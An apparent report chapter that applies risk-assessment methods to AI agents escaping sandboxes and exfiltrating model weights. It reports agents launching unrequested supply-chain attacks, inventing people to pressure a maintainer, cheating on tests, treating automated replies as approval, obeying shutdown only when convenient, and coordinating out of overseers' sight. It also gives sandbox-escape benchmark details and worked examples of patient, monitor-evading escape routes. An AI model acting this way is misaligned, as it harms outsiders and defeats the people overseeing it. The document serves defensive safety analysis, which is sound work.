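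Such a score can compare models, but it is less useful for setting priorities because it is a plain product. Halving any factor halves the result, so every factor has an FV of 1.00 and they all tie. FV can distinguish between events in the fault tree only because the tree contains OR gates, which represent alternative routes for the agent. To choose between barriers using the framework, a developer would first have to work out which barriers affect each condition and which routes would remain open if one barrier improved.

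## Can chance describe an agent that chooses its route?

The importance scores and the totals behind them both use a fixed probability for each failure. That is reasonable for a pump, which does not choose when to break down, but an agent can survey its surroundings, target the weakest combination of barriers, and switch to another when the developer strengthens that one. Some critics of PRA conclude that fixed probabilities are misleading wherever there is an intelligent opponent.

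The argument is right that fault trees treat basic events as matters of chance and that some agents search, as the July agents did for a server with internet access. Whether this makes the numbers misleading depends on what each number measures and what the developer wants to use it to decide. Analysts of terrorism have argued over the same question.

### The dispute over terrorism

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of bioterrorism modelled on reactor studies. Its event tree had 17 stages, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, from National Academies Press. The stages ran from how often a group would attack, through its choice of target and pathogen, to whether anyone would detect the release. Experts supplied a probability for every choice the terrorists might make.

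That description comes from a review the department had requested, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), by the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body separate from the nuclear regulator. Five members of the review committee argued in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that the method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look like an insignificant risk. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of planes as weapons, and the method would have multiplied them. This argument is weaker than it seems, because any one detailed scenario should have a small probability, and it is the sum over all the scenarios that matters.

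The committee's better point was that terrorists respond to defences. Another chapter of the review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (National Academies Press), recommends models in which the attacker picks whichever option does the most damage. The model calculates the attacker's choice, so the analyst no longer has to guess it. The committee wanted these models in addition to event trees, but it also said that nobody should base decisions on the 2006 assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults.

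DHS (2008) had already disputed a harsher draft, which called PRA the wrong framework for such risks. The department said its intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they supplied the probabilities. It also thought it unrealistic to assume that attackers always know which option will do the most harm, since the government's own models could not always predict that.

Barry Ezell and four co-authors sided with the department in 2010, claiming that estimating probabilities from current knowledge is fundamentally the same for terrorism as for engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, responded with a hypothetical case. An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The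 defender can prepare for one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or for both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000.

B looks like the one to defend against. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work, and will switch to the other if it won't. The expected deaths then depend on what the attacker can learn:

| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Defend against A | Defend against B | Split the defence |
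|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating the defence on B is best only if the attacker learns nothing decisive. Brown and Cox recommend the choice with the smallest worst case, which here means splitting the defence. In the last row, there is also a 28% chance that the attacker doesn't attack, because they discover that neither attack would work.

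Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. But they did not reject PRA altogether, and wrote that its usefulness "depends on how it is done".

An expert can account for an opponent's intelligence in a single probability, but that probability describes how the opponent would respond to today's defences. It is least reliable for predicting what will happen after the defences change, which is what a developer most wants to know.

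### Whether a flaw exists and whether the agent finds it

In the running example, the probability of a usable sandbox flaw (A) is 0.1. This could mean either of two things, and the difference matters once an agent can try more than once. (All the variations below are invented.)

Suppose 1 sandbox in 10 has a flaw, and any agent that tries will find it. An agent that tries the same sandbox ten times is then no more likely to succeed than one that tries once, because repeated tries cannot create a flaw, so A stays at 0.1.

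Now suppose every sandbox has flaws, and each independent try has a 1 in 10 chance of finding one. The chance of finding at least one in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. This triples the probability that the weights leave, from 0.00031 to 0.00094 per attempt.

Most real sandboxes probably lie in between. If 1 sandbox in 5 has a flaw and each try at a flawed sandbox finds it half the time, a single try succeeds 10% of the time, as before, but ten tries succeed only 20% of the time. However long the agent searches, its chance of success cannot exceed the share of sandboxes with a flaw. A test that gives each agent one try would show the same success rate in all these cases, although the risk from a persistent agent differs greatly between them.

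Repeated tries can also expose the agent. If each failed try has a 1 in 5 chance of triggering an alarm that ends the run, an agent allowed up to ten independent tries succeeds about 34% of the time, compared with 65% without the alarm. A developer can therefore limit a searching agent either by removing flaws or by making failed tries more likely to end the run.

If all the probabilities describe conditions that exist, the fault tree already allows for an agent that chooses well, because its OR gates amount to assuming that the agent finds whichever route is open. An agent that had to pick blindly between the ordinary route to the weights (C and E) and the administrator credential (K) would get the weights only about half as often. The total of 0.00031 is therefore an upper limit for an agent that can choose its route, provided the tree is complete and the agent tries at a random moment.

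### Closing a route, and waiting for one

If the agent has to search, closing a route can achieve much less than the importance scores suggest. Suppose the agent has time for ten tries at one barrier and one try at each of the others, all independent. The internet connection is on or off for the whole attempt, so extra tries don't help there. The agent does best by using all ten tries to look for the administrator credential, which raises the total to 0.0016.

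Eliminating that credential reduces the total by only 38%, to 0.0010, because the agent can then spend its ten tries on the store credential. A developer might expect a 90% reduction because the other probabilities appear unchanged.

An agent can also wait for a good opportunity. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success is high enough, so a more patient attacker strikes less often but succeeds more often. Suppose agents check their surroundings 1,000 times a year, using only commands they are allowed to run, and make an attempt only if the internet is on and an administrator credential is exposed. Both conditions hold in 1 check out of 2,000, so there is one attempt every two years instead of ten a year. Each attempt succeeds unless monitoring stops it, so its probability of success is 0.2. The weights leave about once in ten years, 32 times as often as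 in the original example, while the drop in recorded attempts looks like a dramatic improvement.

The analysis might influence which route the agent chooses. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five attacks by likelihood and chooses the middle one, expecting strong defences against the attacks at the top and little chance of success with those at the bottom. The attacks ranked most likely then never happen. A developer can at least keep its fault tree where its agents cannot read it.

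### What attack trees change

Security engineers often use attack trees, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier helped to popularise in the 1990s. An attack tree has the same AND and OR gates as a fault tree, but the top event is the attacker's goal and the bottom events are actions the attacker has to take. The analyst asks how much time, money, skill or equipment each action would take and whether a particular attacker has enough, rather than how often the action happens.

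The arithmetic changes too. The analyst adds the costs at an AND gate, because the attacker has to complete every branch, and takes the lowest cost at an OR gate, because the attacker can choose which branch to follow.

Leaving monitoring aside, suppose an agent needs 20 hours to find a sandbox flaw, 5 to find a route online, 10 to find the store credential, 30 to get around the limit on outgoing data and 15 to find the administrator credential. The fastest way to the weights takes 20 + 5 + 15 = 40 hours. If the developer removes the administrator credential, the agent must use the ordinary route, which takes 20 + 5 + 10 + 30 = 65 hours.

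That change prevents an agent whose run ends after 50 hours from escaping, unless someone has left internet access on. An agent with 80 hours can still escape. The fault tree represents the same change as a halving of the total, which describes neither agent. The attack tree also shows that the length of the run, which the developer controls, is a barrier, and the fault tree omits it.

The resources an attack needs are no easier to estimate than its probability, and they fall as models improve. An attack tree also assumes that the agent wants to reach the goal and knows which route takes the fewest resources, so it shows what an agent could do but not how often it would do it. Every new defence also changes the tree, because defences such as monitoring software may have flaws of their own.

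### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Systems-safety engineers have a different objection, which would apply even if agents never searched for anything. Fault trees focus on things that fail, but an accident can happen when every part works as its designers intended. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a theory that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts using the method based on it, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), look for unsafe control actions rather than broken parts.

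Suppose the developer's procedure allows an engineer 30 minutes to respond to an alarm, but an agent can copy the weights in 20. The alarm sounds immediately, and the engineer halts the agent after 25 minutes, when it has already copied the weights. The alarm worked and the engineer followed the procedure, but the procedure was at fault because it was written for a slower agent.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues applied the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025). They list four ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to take it when it is needed, take it when it is not needed, take it at the wrong time, or keep it up for the wrong length of time. An order to halt an agent could go wrong in any of these ways. For instance, staff might lift the order before revoking the credential the agent found. Barrett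 and colleagues expect timing and duration problems to be especially hard to solve because AI and humans can work at such different speeds.

They then sort the causes by their place in the control loop:

- the controller's rules for choosing an action, which may be flawed or out of date
- the controller's picture of the system under control
- the system itself, which includes the AI
- the actuators that carry out commands, and the sensors that report back
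- delays

In one of their scenarios, an AI has different goals from those its operators assume, and it obeys a shutdown command only when doing so does not interfere with its own goals. They classify the cause as a failure in the controller's picture of the system. A fault tree might record the same event as "shutdown fails", which could lead an engineer to inspect the shutdown switch even though it works.

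Someone responsible for a particular system can use the classification to look for the causes of a loss of control, while a regulator can use it to see what a property of AI, such as its speed, might lead to.

The study covers only a simple case, in which humans control an operating system that contains AI. Barrett and colleagues leave out interactions among AI agents, so their table would not cover the coordination behind the attack on Hugging Face. They also say that no method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

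STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot replace a PRA in a calculation. It mainly adds a systematic way to find events that the calculation would otherwise omit. For example, "halt order arrives after the copy is complete" could go into the fault tree as a cause of M, the failure of monitoring to stop the agent.

### What still works against an agent that adapts

The objection affects the minimal cut sets least. However an agent chooses its route, and however long it waits, it must complete one of the four cut sets to get the weights out, unless the analyst has missed a route. An adaptive agent makes such omissions more dangerous, because it may look for the route the analyst overlooked. The review of the bioterrorism assessment recommends red teaming, in which people play the attackers, as an inexpensive way to discover what a defender has missed. It also notes that red teaming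 does not directly show how to divide money between defences.

Analysts can still use probabilities if they estimate them for a particular type of agent, which the problem of hidden skill already requires. Brown and Cox show that averaging over types can even reverse the advice. In their hypothetical record, 46% of A attacks succeeded but only 11% of B attacks did, so A looks like the weak point.

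| Attacker | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed more often by route B. Route A looks poorly defended only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens A and both groups switch to B, their success rates roughly double. Pooled tests of AI models could mislead a developer in the same way if the strongest models favoured one route.

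Unlike the department, the developer can run the same model against the same barriers many times, then close a route and run the model again. The second set of runs shows where the agent goes instead, so the developer need not assume that the other probabilities stay the same. Where no such test is possible, a framework explored by Rios and Rios Insua in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* may help, as it covers decisions that involve intelligent opponents and uncertain outcomes.

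A worst-route bound does not require predicting which route the agent will choose. The analyst assumes that the agent gets past every barrier that skill can defeat, and keeps probabilities only for the rest. Suppose the developer is choosing between better monitoring and a hardware limit on outgoing data. No credential can lift the limit, and it fails 1 time in 100 for reasons unrelated to the agent.

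| Change | Total with the original probabilities | Worst-route bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00031 | 0.2 |
| Halve monitoring failures | 0.00016 | 0.1 |
| Add the hardware limit | 0.000017 | 0.002 |

The hardware limit is better on both measures, so a developer that can afford it can choose it without determining how clever the agent is. The bounds still assume that monitoring stops four agents out of five. If the agent can always evade monitoring, the first two bounds rise to 1 and the third rises only to 0.01.

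The department's complaint that such models are unrealistic applies to these bounds if anyone reads them as forecasts. At ten attempts a year, a bound of 0.2 would mean forecasting the loss of the weights twice a year, which is far too pessimistic for most agents. The bounds are useful for comparing designs and for finding barriers that hold even if the estimate of the agent's skill is badly wrong.

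The objection most weakens the calculated yearly total, which holds only for one kind of agent, making a stated number of tries against the defences in place when the developer measured the probabilities. It affects the estimates for staff mistakes, such as leaving internet access on, less because employees do not usually make mistakes to suit the agent, although a patient agent can wait for one.

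## How often agents act outside their limits

Every frequency in the running example depends on the assumption of ten escape attempts a year. With 100 attempts a year and the same barriers, the weights would escape about once every 32 years instead of once every 320.

A capability test measures what a system can do when told to, so it cannot show how often agents act outside their limits. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a simulated company network with hardened defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Because AISI had told the models to attack, the result helps estimate branch probabilities but not how often either Astra model would attack unasked.

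An agent's tendency to act outside its limits is called its propensity, and it does not necessarily increase with skill. According to OpenAI figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol, the weaker hacker, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The benchmark *ScopeBench* (2026) separates propensity from skill by running each task with no limits on the agent and again with a written list of prohibitions, keeping the environment, objective and scoring the same. In a pilot, giving the limits in a casual message rather than a formal brief made no significant difference.

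### Completing, stopping or escaping

A figure such as 48% is hard to apply elsewhere, because it depends partly on how long the testers let the agent keep trying. Bouke deals with this in a competing-hazards model, which follows a run one try at a time. (Bouke calls each try an attempt, but it is a smaller unit than an escape attempt in the event tree.) At each try the agent may:

- complete the task within its limits, with probability s
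- stop safely, by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a human, with probability g
- escape its scope, meaning that an action outside its limits takes effect, with probability e
- carry on to the next try.

The first three end the run. A monitor that can halt the agent adds another way for the run to end, with probability d. Each of these probabilities is a hazard, the chance that the run ends that way now, given that it has lasted this long. These hazards compete because a run can end in only one way.

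In general, the chance of escape within K tries is the sum, over all the tries, of the chance that the run lasts until that try multiplied by the escape hazard there. If the hazards stay constant and h = s + g + e + d, the sum simplifies to

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

The bracket is the chance that the run has ended within K tries, and e/h is the share of endings that are escapes.

Bouke compares two agents that each have ten tries and never stop safely. For the first, e and s are both 0.01, and the chance of escape is about 0.091 (Bouke gives 0.092). For the second, both are 0.10, and the chance is 0.446. With unlimited tries, both agents would escape half the time, but the first usually runs out of its ten tries before anything happens. A ten-try test would therefore make it look almost five times as safe.

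The formula also shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. In this invented comparison, each try has a 1 in 100 chance of escape.

| Task and agent | s | g | e | Escape within 50 tries | Escape with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task, agent never gives up | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 | 10% | 10% |
| Impossible task, agent never gives up | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 39% | 100% |
| Impossible task, agent sometimes gives up | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 18% | 20% |

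A developer who will tolerate a chance of escape ε can solve the formula for the number of tries to allow:

K ≤ ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h)

For a tolerance of 10%, the limit is 10 tries in the second row and 13 in the third. The first row needs no limit because its risk never exceeds 10%. Bouke cautions that this works only if the hazards stay the same when the budget changes, and an agent that knows it is running out of tries may behave differently.

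There is some evidence that impossible tasks make agents more likely to act outside their limits. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

### Trying and getting through

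Bouke splits the escape hazard in two:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits, and b is the chance that the boundary lets it take effect. In an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, which Bouke cites, agents running one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In another evaluation, the agent attempted such actions in 23 of 25 runs (92%) but succeeded in only 3 (12%). The second agent tried slightly more often but met a stronger boundary, so success rates alone would make it look much better behaved.

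The event tree's initiating event is an unauthorised command, whether or not a barrier stops it, so its frequency should come from the attempts. Starting from the 41% and then multiplying by the chance that the sandbox fails would count the first barrier twice.

The formula's split is not entirely clean, because what an agent tries depends on its tools and on whether the boundary blocked it earlier. A developer therefore cannot look up *a* as a fixed trait of a model and reuse it.

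### Forgotten limits and missing exits

An agent on a long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the summary keeps the goal but drops the prohibitions. Five models did simulated office and engineering work, such as sorting email or migrating a dataset, and always had a permitted way to finish. The researchers independently varied whether the task was urgent, whether the summary omitted the prohibitions, and whether a forbidden action would work if tried. They counted a violation only if it had an effect in the simulated environment.

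Over 1,200 runs, 300 in each row, the results were:

| Limits in the agent's working text | Forbidden action available | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | No | 0% |
| Intact | Yes | 9.33% |
| Omitted | No | 0% |
| Omitted | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros that Ying and colleagues present as findings follow from the study's design. If no forbidden action can work, no run can contain a violation, whatever the agent is inclined to do. The informative comparison is between 9.33% and 55%. Urgency had a much smaller effect, raising the overall rate from 14.5% to 17.7%.

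In ten other kinds of work that combined urgency, missing limits and a forbidden action, the violation rate was 62%, ranging from 30% for one model to 92% for another. When the experimenters restored the limits and changed nothing else, none of 250 runs had a violation. Compaction itself did no harm, since in four of the ten kinds of work the violation rate was 0% when the summaries kept the limits and 87% when they dropped them.

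These agents could not see the limits they broke. Their actions would still count as initiating events because the operators had not authorised them, but the problem is unusually easy to fix. A developer can keep the limits out of the material that gets summarised. The frequency of attempts therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

How often an agent acts outside its limits also depends on whether it has an acceptable way to give up. In Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests for a coding task contradict its instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a human. Bouke reads this as consistent with a higher g. But the benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome, so the option may also have made the agent less inclined to cheat.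 Cheating on a test is quite different from leaving a sandbox, so neither percentage should be used in an event tree. The sixfold drop is still a good reason to add the option, provided it works. A misconfiguration kept an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 running even though it tried to abort a task and then tried seven more times to give up.

Testers sometimes deliberately leave a model only one option. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which models threatened to expose a fictional user's affair, the researchers closed off the alternatives to blackmail. That year AISI criticised much of this research for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. The experimenters replied that extreme demonstrations help identify real dangers. Both positions are reasonable, but such a demonstration can't show how often agents would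 behave this way in ordinary work, because nobody knows how often that work leaves them no other option. Ying and colleagues did include control conditions, but their 55% can't be treated as a frequency until someone measures how often real summaries leave out the limits.

### Attacks nobody asked for

AISI's *Incident Report* (July 2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving its code, but the maintainer refused.

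The average was 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Agents acted outside their limits in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those two conditions. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Neither the internet access nor the faulty prompts fully explain the attacks, since the other five models had the same access and AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

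AISI then studied the behaviour in simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a complete supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. This reverses the order of Astra and Sol in OpenAI's test, where Sol was the one that strayed.

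The 29.2% also describes agents that are already stuck, because Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* notes that the model started from a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI's paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), adds that most runs used maximum reasoning effort and all had the cyber safeguards off, and that these safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the agent to listed local systems, it still occasionally carried out complete attacks. Astra often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

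Starting a run in the middle can produce very high rates. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These are conditional probabilities, which apply only once a run has reached such a point. If only 1 run in 1,000 did so (an invented figure), the rate per run from this cause would be below 1 in 1,000.

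Agents that suspect they are being tested could bias these rates in either direction. They may behave better than usual, or they may attack because they think nobody real will suffer. AISI's later investigation found signs of such attacks. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall when researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 would agree that an attack was harmful and then go ahead, often after wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. An analyst therefore has to count what agents do and not rely on what they say about their own conduct.

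### What the evaluations leave out

Bouke checked 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found none that records everything the competing-hazards model needs. Of the 102, 87 record violations of some kind, but only 26 treat safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 20 do both. Ninety don't report whether the agent knew its budget. The evaluations count tries in 17 different units, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time.

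The most damaging omission may be that 79 evaluations do not separate agents that ran out of tries from agents that failed in some other way. In an invented example, 100 runs have a limit of ten tries each, and the published result is 10 escapes and 90 failures, which could arise in two ways. If 10 agents escaped on the first try and the other 90 then gave up, the hazard is 0.1 per try and a longer limit changes nothing. If the 90 were still trying when they reached the limit, the hazard is only about 0.01 per try, but doubling the limit raises the share that escape from 10% to 19%.

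Missing details can also make findings seem to conflict when they may not. One study found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs, at low or maximum reasoning effort. Among the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, use of the unauthorised message board rose from about zero at the lowest effort settings to about 7% at the highest. Bouke suggests both findings can be right. The first study used solvable tasks and blocked the forbidden tools, so b was zero and the study could not have recorded a violation however often the agents tried.

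Bouke designed both the model and the audit, so the audit's questions favour what the model requires. A second reader agreed with the first about what counts as one try in only half of a sample of 30. Even when every doubtful answer is resolved in the evaluations' favour, no evaluation that releases step-by-step records meets all the conditions.

### From runs to a year

To get a yearly frequency, an analyst multiplies the number of runs by the chance that a run includes an unauthorised act, separately for each kind of work, and adds the results. The running example's ten attempts could arise like this (all invented):

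| Kind of run | Runs per year | Chance per run | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity tests | 100 | 8% | 8 |

Cybersecurity tests make up one run in 10,000 but four-fifths of the attempts. Applying the 8% rate to every run would give about 80,000 attempts a year, which is almost certainly far too high for solvable tasks with the safeguards on. The tests and the ordinary work also need separate event trees if only the tests have open internet access.

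Real figures may be just as lopsided. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four serious incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. All four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The rate was about one serious incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, but the rate of all attempts, including minor and blocked ones, could be much higher.

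Clean results are less reassuring than they seem. If 250 runs contain no violation, the true rate could still be about 1.2% at 95% confidence, which would mean 12,000 violations in a million runs. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 500,000 would take about 1.5 million clean runs of the same kind. OpenAI also cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

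The expected number of attempts rises in proportion to the number of runs. A thousand runs, each with a 1% chance of an attempt, will produce ten attempts on average even if the runs are not independent, although dependent runs may produce them in a cluster. Allowing more tries per run does not scale this way, because a run can end before all its tries are used. With Bouke's hazards of 0.10 for both escape and completion, one agent with ten tries escapes 45% of the time. Ten independent agents with one try each have a 65% chance that at least one escapes, because one agent completing the task does not stop the others.

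The count of attempts also needs correcting when runs share findings. In AISI's July tests, an agent left instructions and accounts on a public site, and later agents found and used them. The 10 runs therefore count as fewer than 10 separate attempts under the event tree's rule.

A developer can improve on all of these estimates with its own logs if they record blocked as well as successful attempts, the kind of work, the safeguards in force and whether the task was solvable. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so reading the transcripts of capability tests can also provide data on propensity.

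## Turning test results into probabilities for sandbox escape and network access

Once an agent makes an attempt, the event tree requires the probability that it leaves the sandbox and the probability that it then reaches the open internet. The running example assumes 0.145 and 0.541. Scores from tests of real models can replace these values only after an analyst corrects them for a particular laboratory, because each score describes the conditions of one test.

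### What a branch probability depends on

A branch probability applies to a model that has passed the earlier stages. It depends on the model, its tools, its budget and the defences it faces. The budget is usually a number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

AISI meant its agents to start outside the protected part of Zero Energy, the hardened network that both Astra models took over. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an outsider would succeed. But an agent that has just left a sandbox may already be on an internal machine, so the accidental starting position may suit the event tree's second stage better than the intended one. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity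 simulation* that AISI will test both positions in the next version, which would give a separate probability for each.

Agents that are placed inside a network also start with their whole budget, while an escaped agent may have used most of its budget getting out. Running both stages in sequence would account for this, but it takes many runs. If the sandbox fails with probability 0.145, 100 runs produce only about 15 escaped agents for estimating the second branch's probability.

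### What ten runs can show

AISI's earlier test network, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer saved version (checkpoint) of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

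Three successes in 10 attempts give an estimated success rate of 30%, and a 95% binomial confidence interval shows how uncertain that estimate is because of chance. The lower end of the interval is the success rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
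|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 0 of 300 (invented) | 0% | 0% to 1% |

The last row has no successes, so the lower end of its interval is zero and the whole 5% chance of error goes to the upper end. A sandbox that failed 1% of the time would still hold through all 300 trials in about one series out of 20. When no trial succeeds, the upper end is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

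The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap substantially. If the two checkpoints were equally able, nine successes would split at least this unevenly between them about 37% of the time. Results on a second AISI network, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before.

A wide interval for one input does not always have much effect on the final probability. In the fault tree, the probability of an open route from the sandbox host to the internet (B) is 0.3. If that estimate came from 3 successes in 10 trials, B could be between 0.07 and 0.65, but the probability that the weights leave would only range from 0.00022 to 0.00045, because many agents that get online use a connection someone left on by mistake.

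GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. The interval of 74% to 100% covers only chance variation between runs on that one network. Another company's network would contain different mistakes, and more runs on Zero Energy would not show how much results vary between networks. They would also be expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 300 runs would cost about $50,000.

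### One try or five

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for the first stage. It introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can escape a container, a common type of sandbox that shares the core of the host machine's operating system. Each of the 18 tasks contains a known weakness. The agent is told that it is in a container and that its goal is to get out, but it has to find the weakness itself. It succeeds if it reads a file outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer, so an agent that escapes is still in a second sandbox.

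In the first round, each model had five runs per task and 2.5 million tokens per run. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each succeeded in about half of its runs. They did well on the easiest tasks, succeeded 40% of the time on the third of five difficulty levels, and never solved a task at the top two levels. Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues had to add new results because Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once.

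The paper compares Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5 (49% elsewhere in the paper). But the Opus 4.5 figure is the share of runs that succeeded, while the Mythos Preview figure is the share of tasks solved in at least one of five runs. Mythos Preview failed 14 of its 90 runs (five on each of 18 tasks), so its success rate per run was about 84%. That is still a large improvement, although some of it may come from a budget of 100 million tokens, 40 times that of the first round.

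A model can solve all 18 tasks at least once without being reliable. If it succeeded in only half its runs on each task, it would have a 56% chance of doing so with five tries at each.

The right rate for the event tree depends on what happens after a failed try. The sandbox crashed in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, typically because the agent had run something destructive. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. If a developer treats crashes as alarms, the 84% rate is the better starting point. If its software restarts the sandbox without alerting anyone and lets the agent continue, the chance of success within several tries is more relevant.

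Telling a model which weakness is present can help it as much as giving it extra tries. This hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks, but made little difference to GPT-5 at larger budgets. The score with hints may be more realistic for agents that can pass findings to one another, as the July agents did.

### Weaknesses planted on purpose

SandboxEscapeBench measures how often an agent exploits a weakness that is known to be present. A real sandbox may not have one, so the analyst has to multiply the score for each type of weakness by the share of sandboxes that have it.

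Suppose 8% of a developer's sandboxes have a simple misconfiguration that the agent always exploits, and another 5% have an unpatched flaw that it exploits 40% of the time (both shares are invented). The probability of a usable sandbox flaw is then 0.08 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.10, as in the running example. Weighting each type of flaw by how common it is works better than using the benchmark's average, which weights every task equally. Marchand and colleagues say that their easiest tasks resemble mistakes that occur in developer tools and hurried prototypes, so those tasks probably deserve more weight.

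The only way to learn how often sandboxes have weaknesses is to examine them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one suitable tool, SandboxEval, which checks an evaluation framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. A developer could run similar checks on a random sample of its own sandboxes.

Such checks find only the weaknesses someone thought to look for. SandboxEscapeBench has the same limitation because it uses known flaws to keep the test stable, whereas the July agents got online through an unknown one. Even in the benchmark, models found four unintended ways out, including default login credentials.

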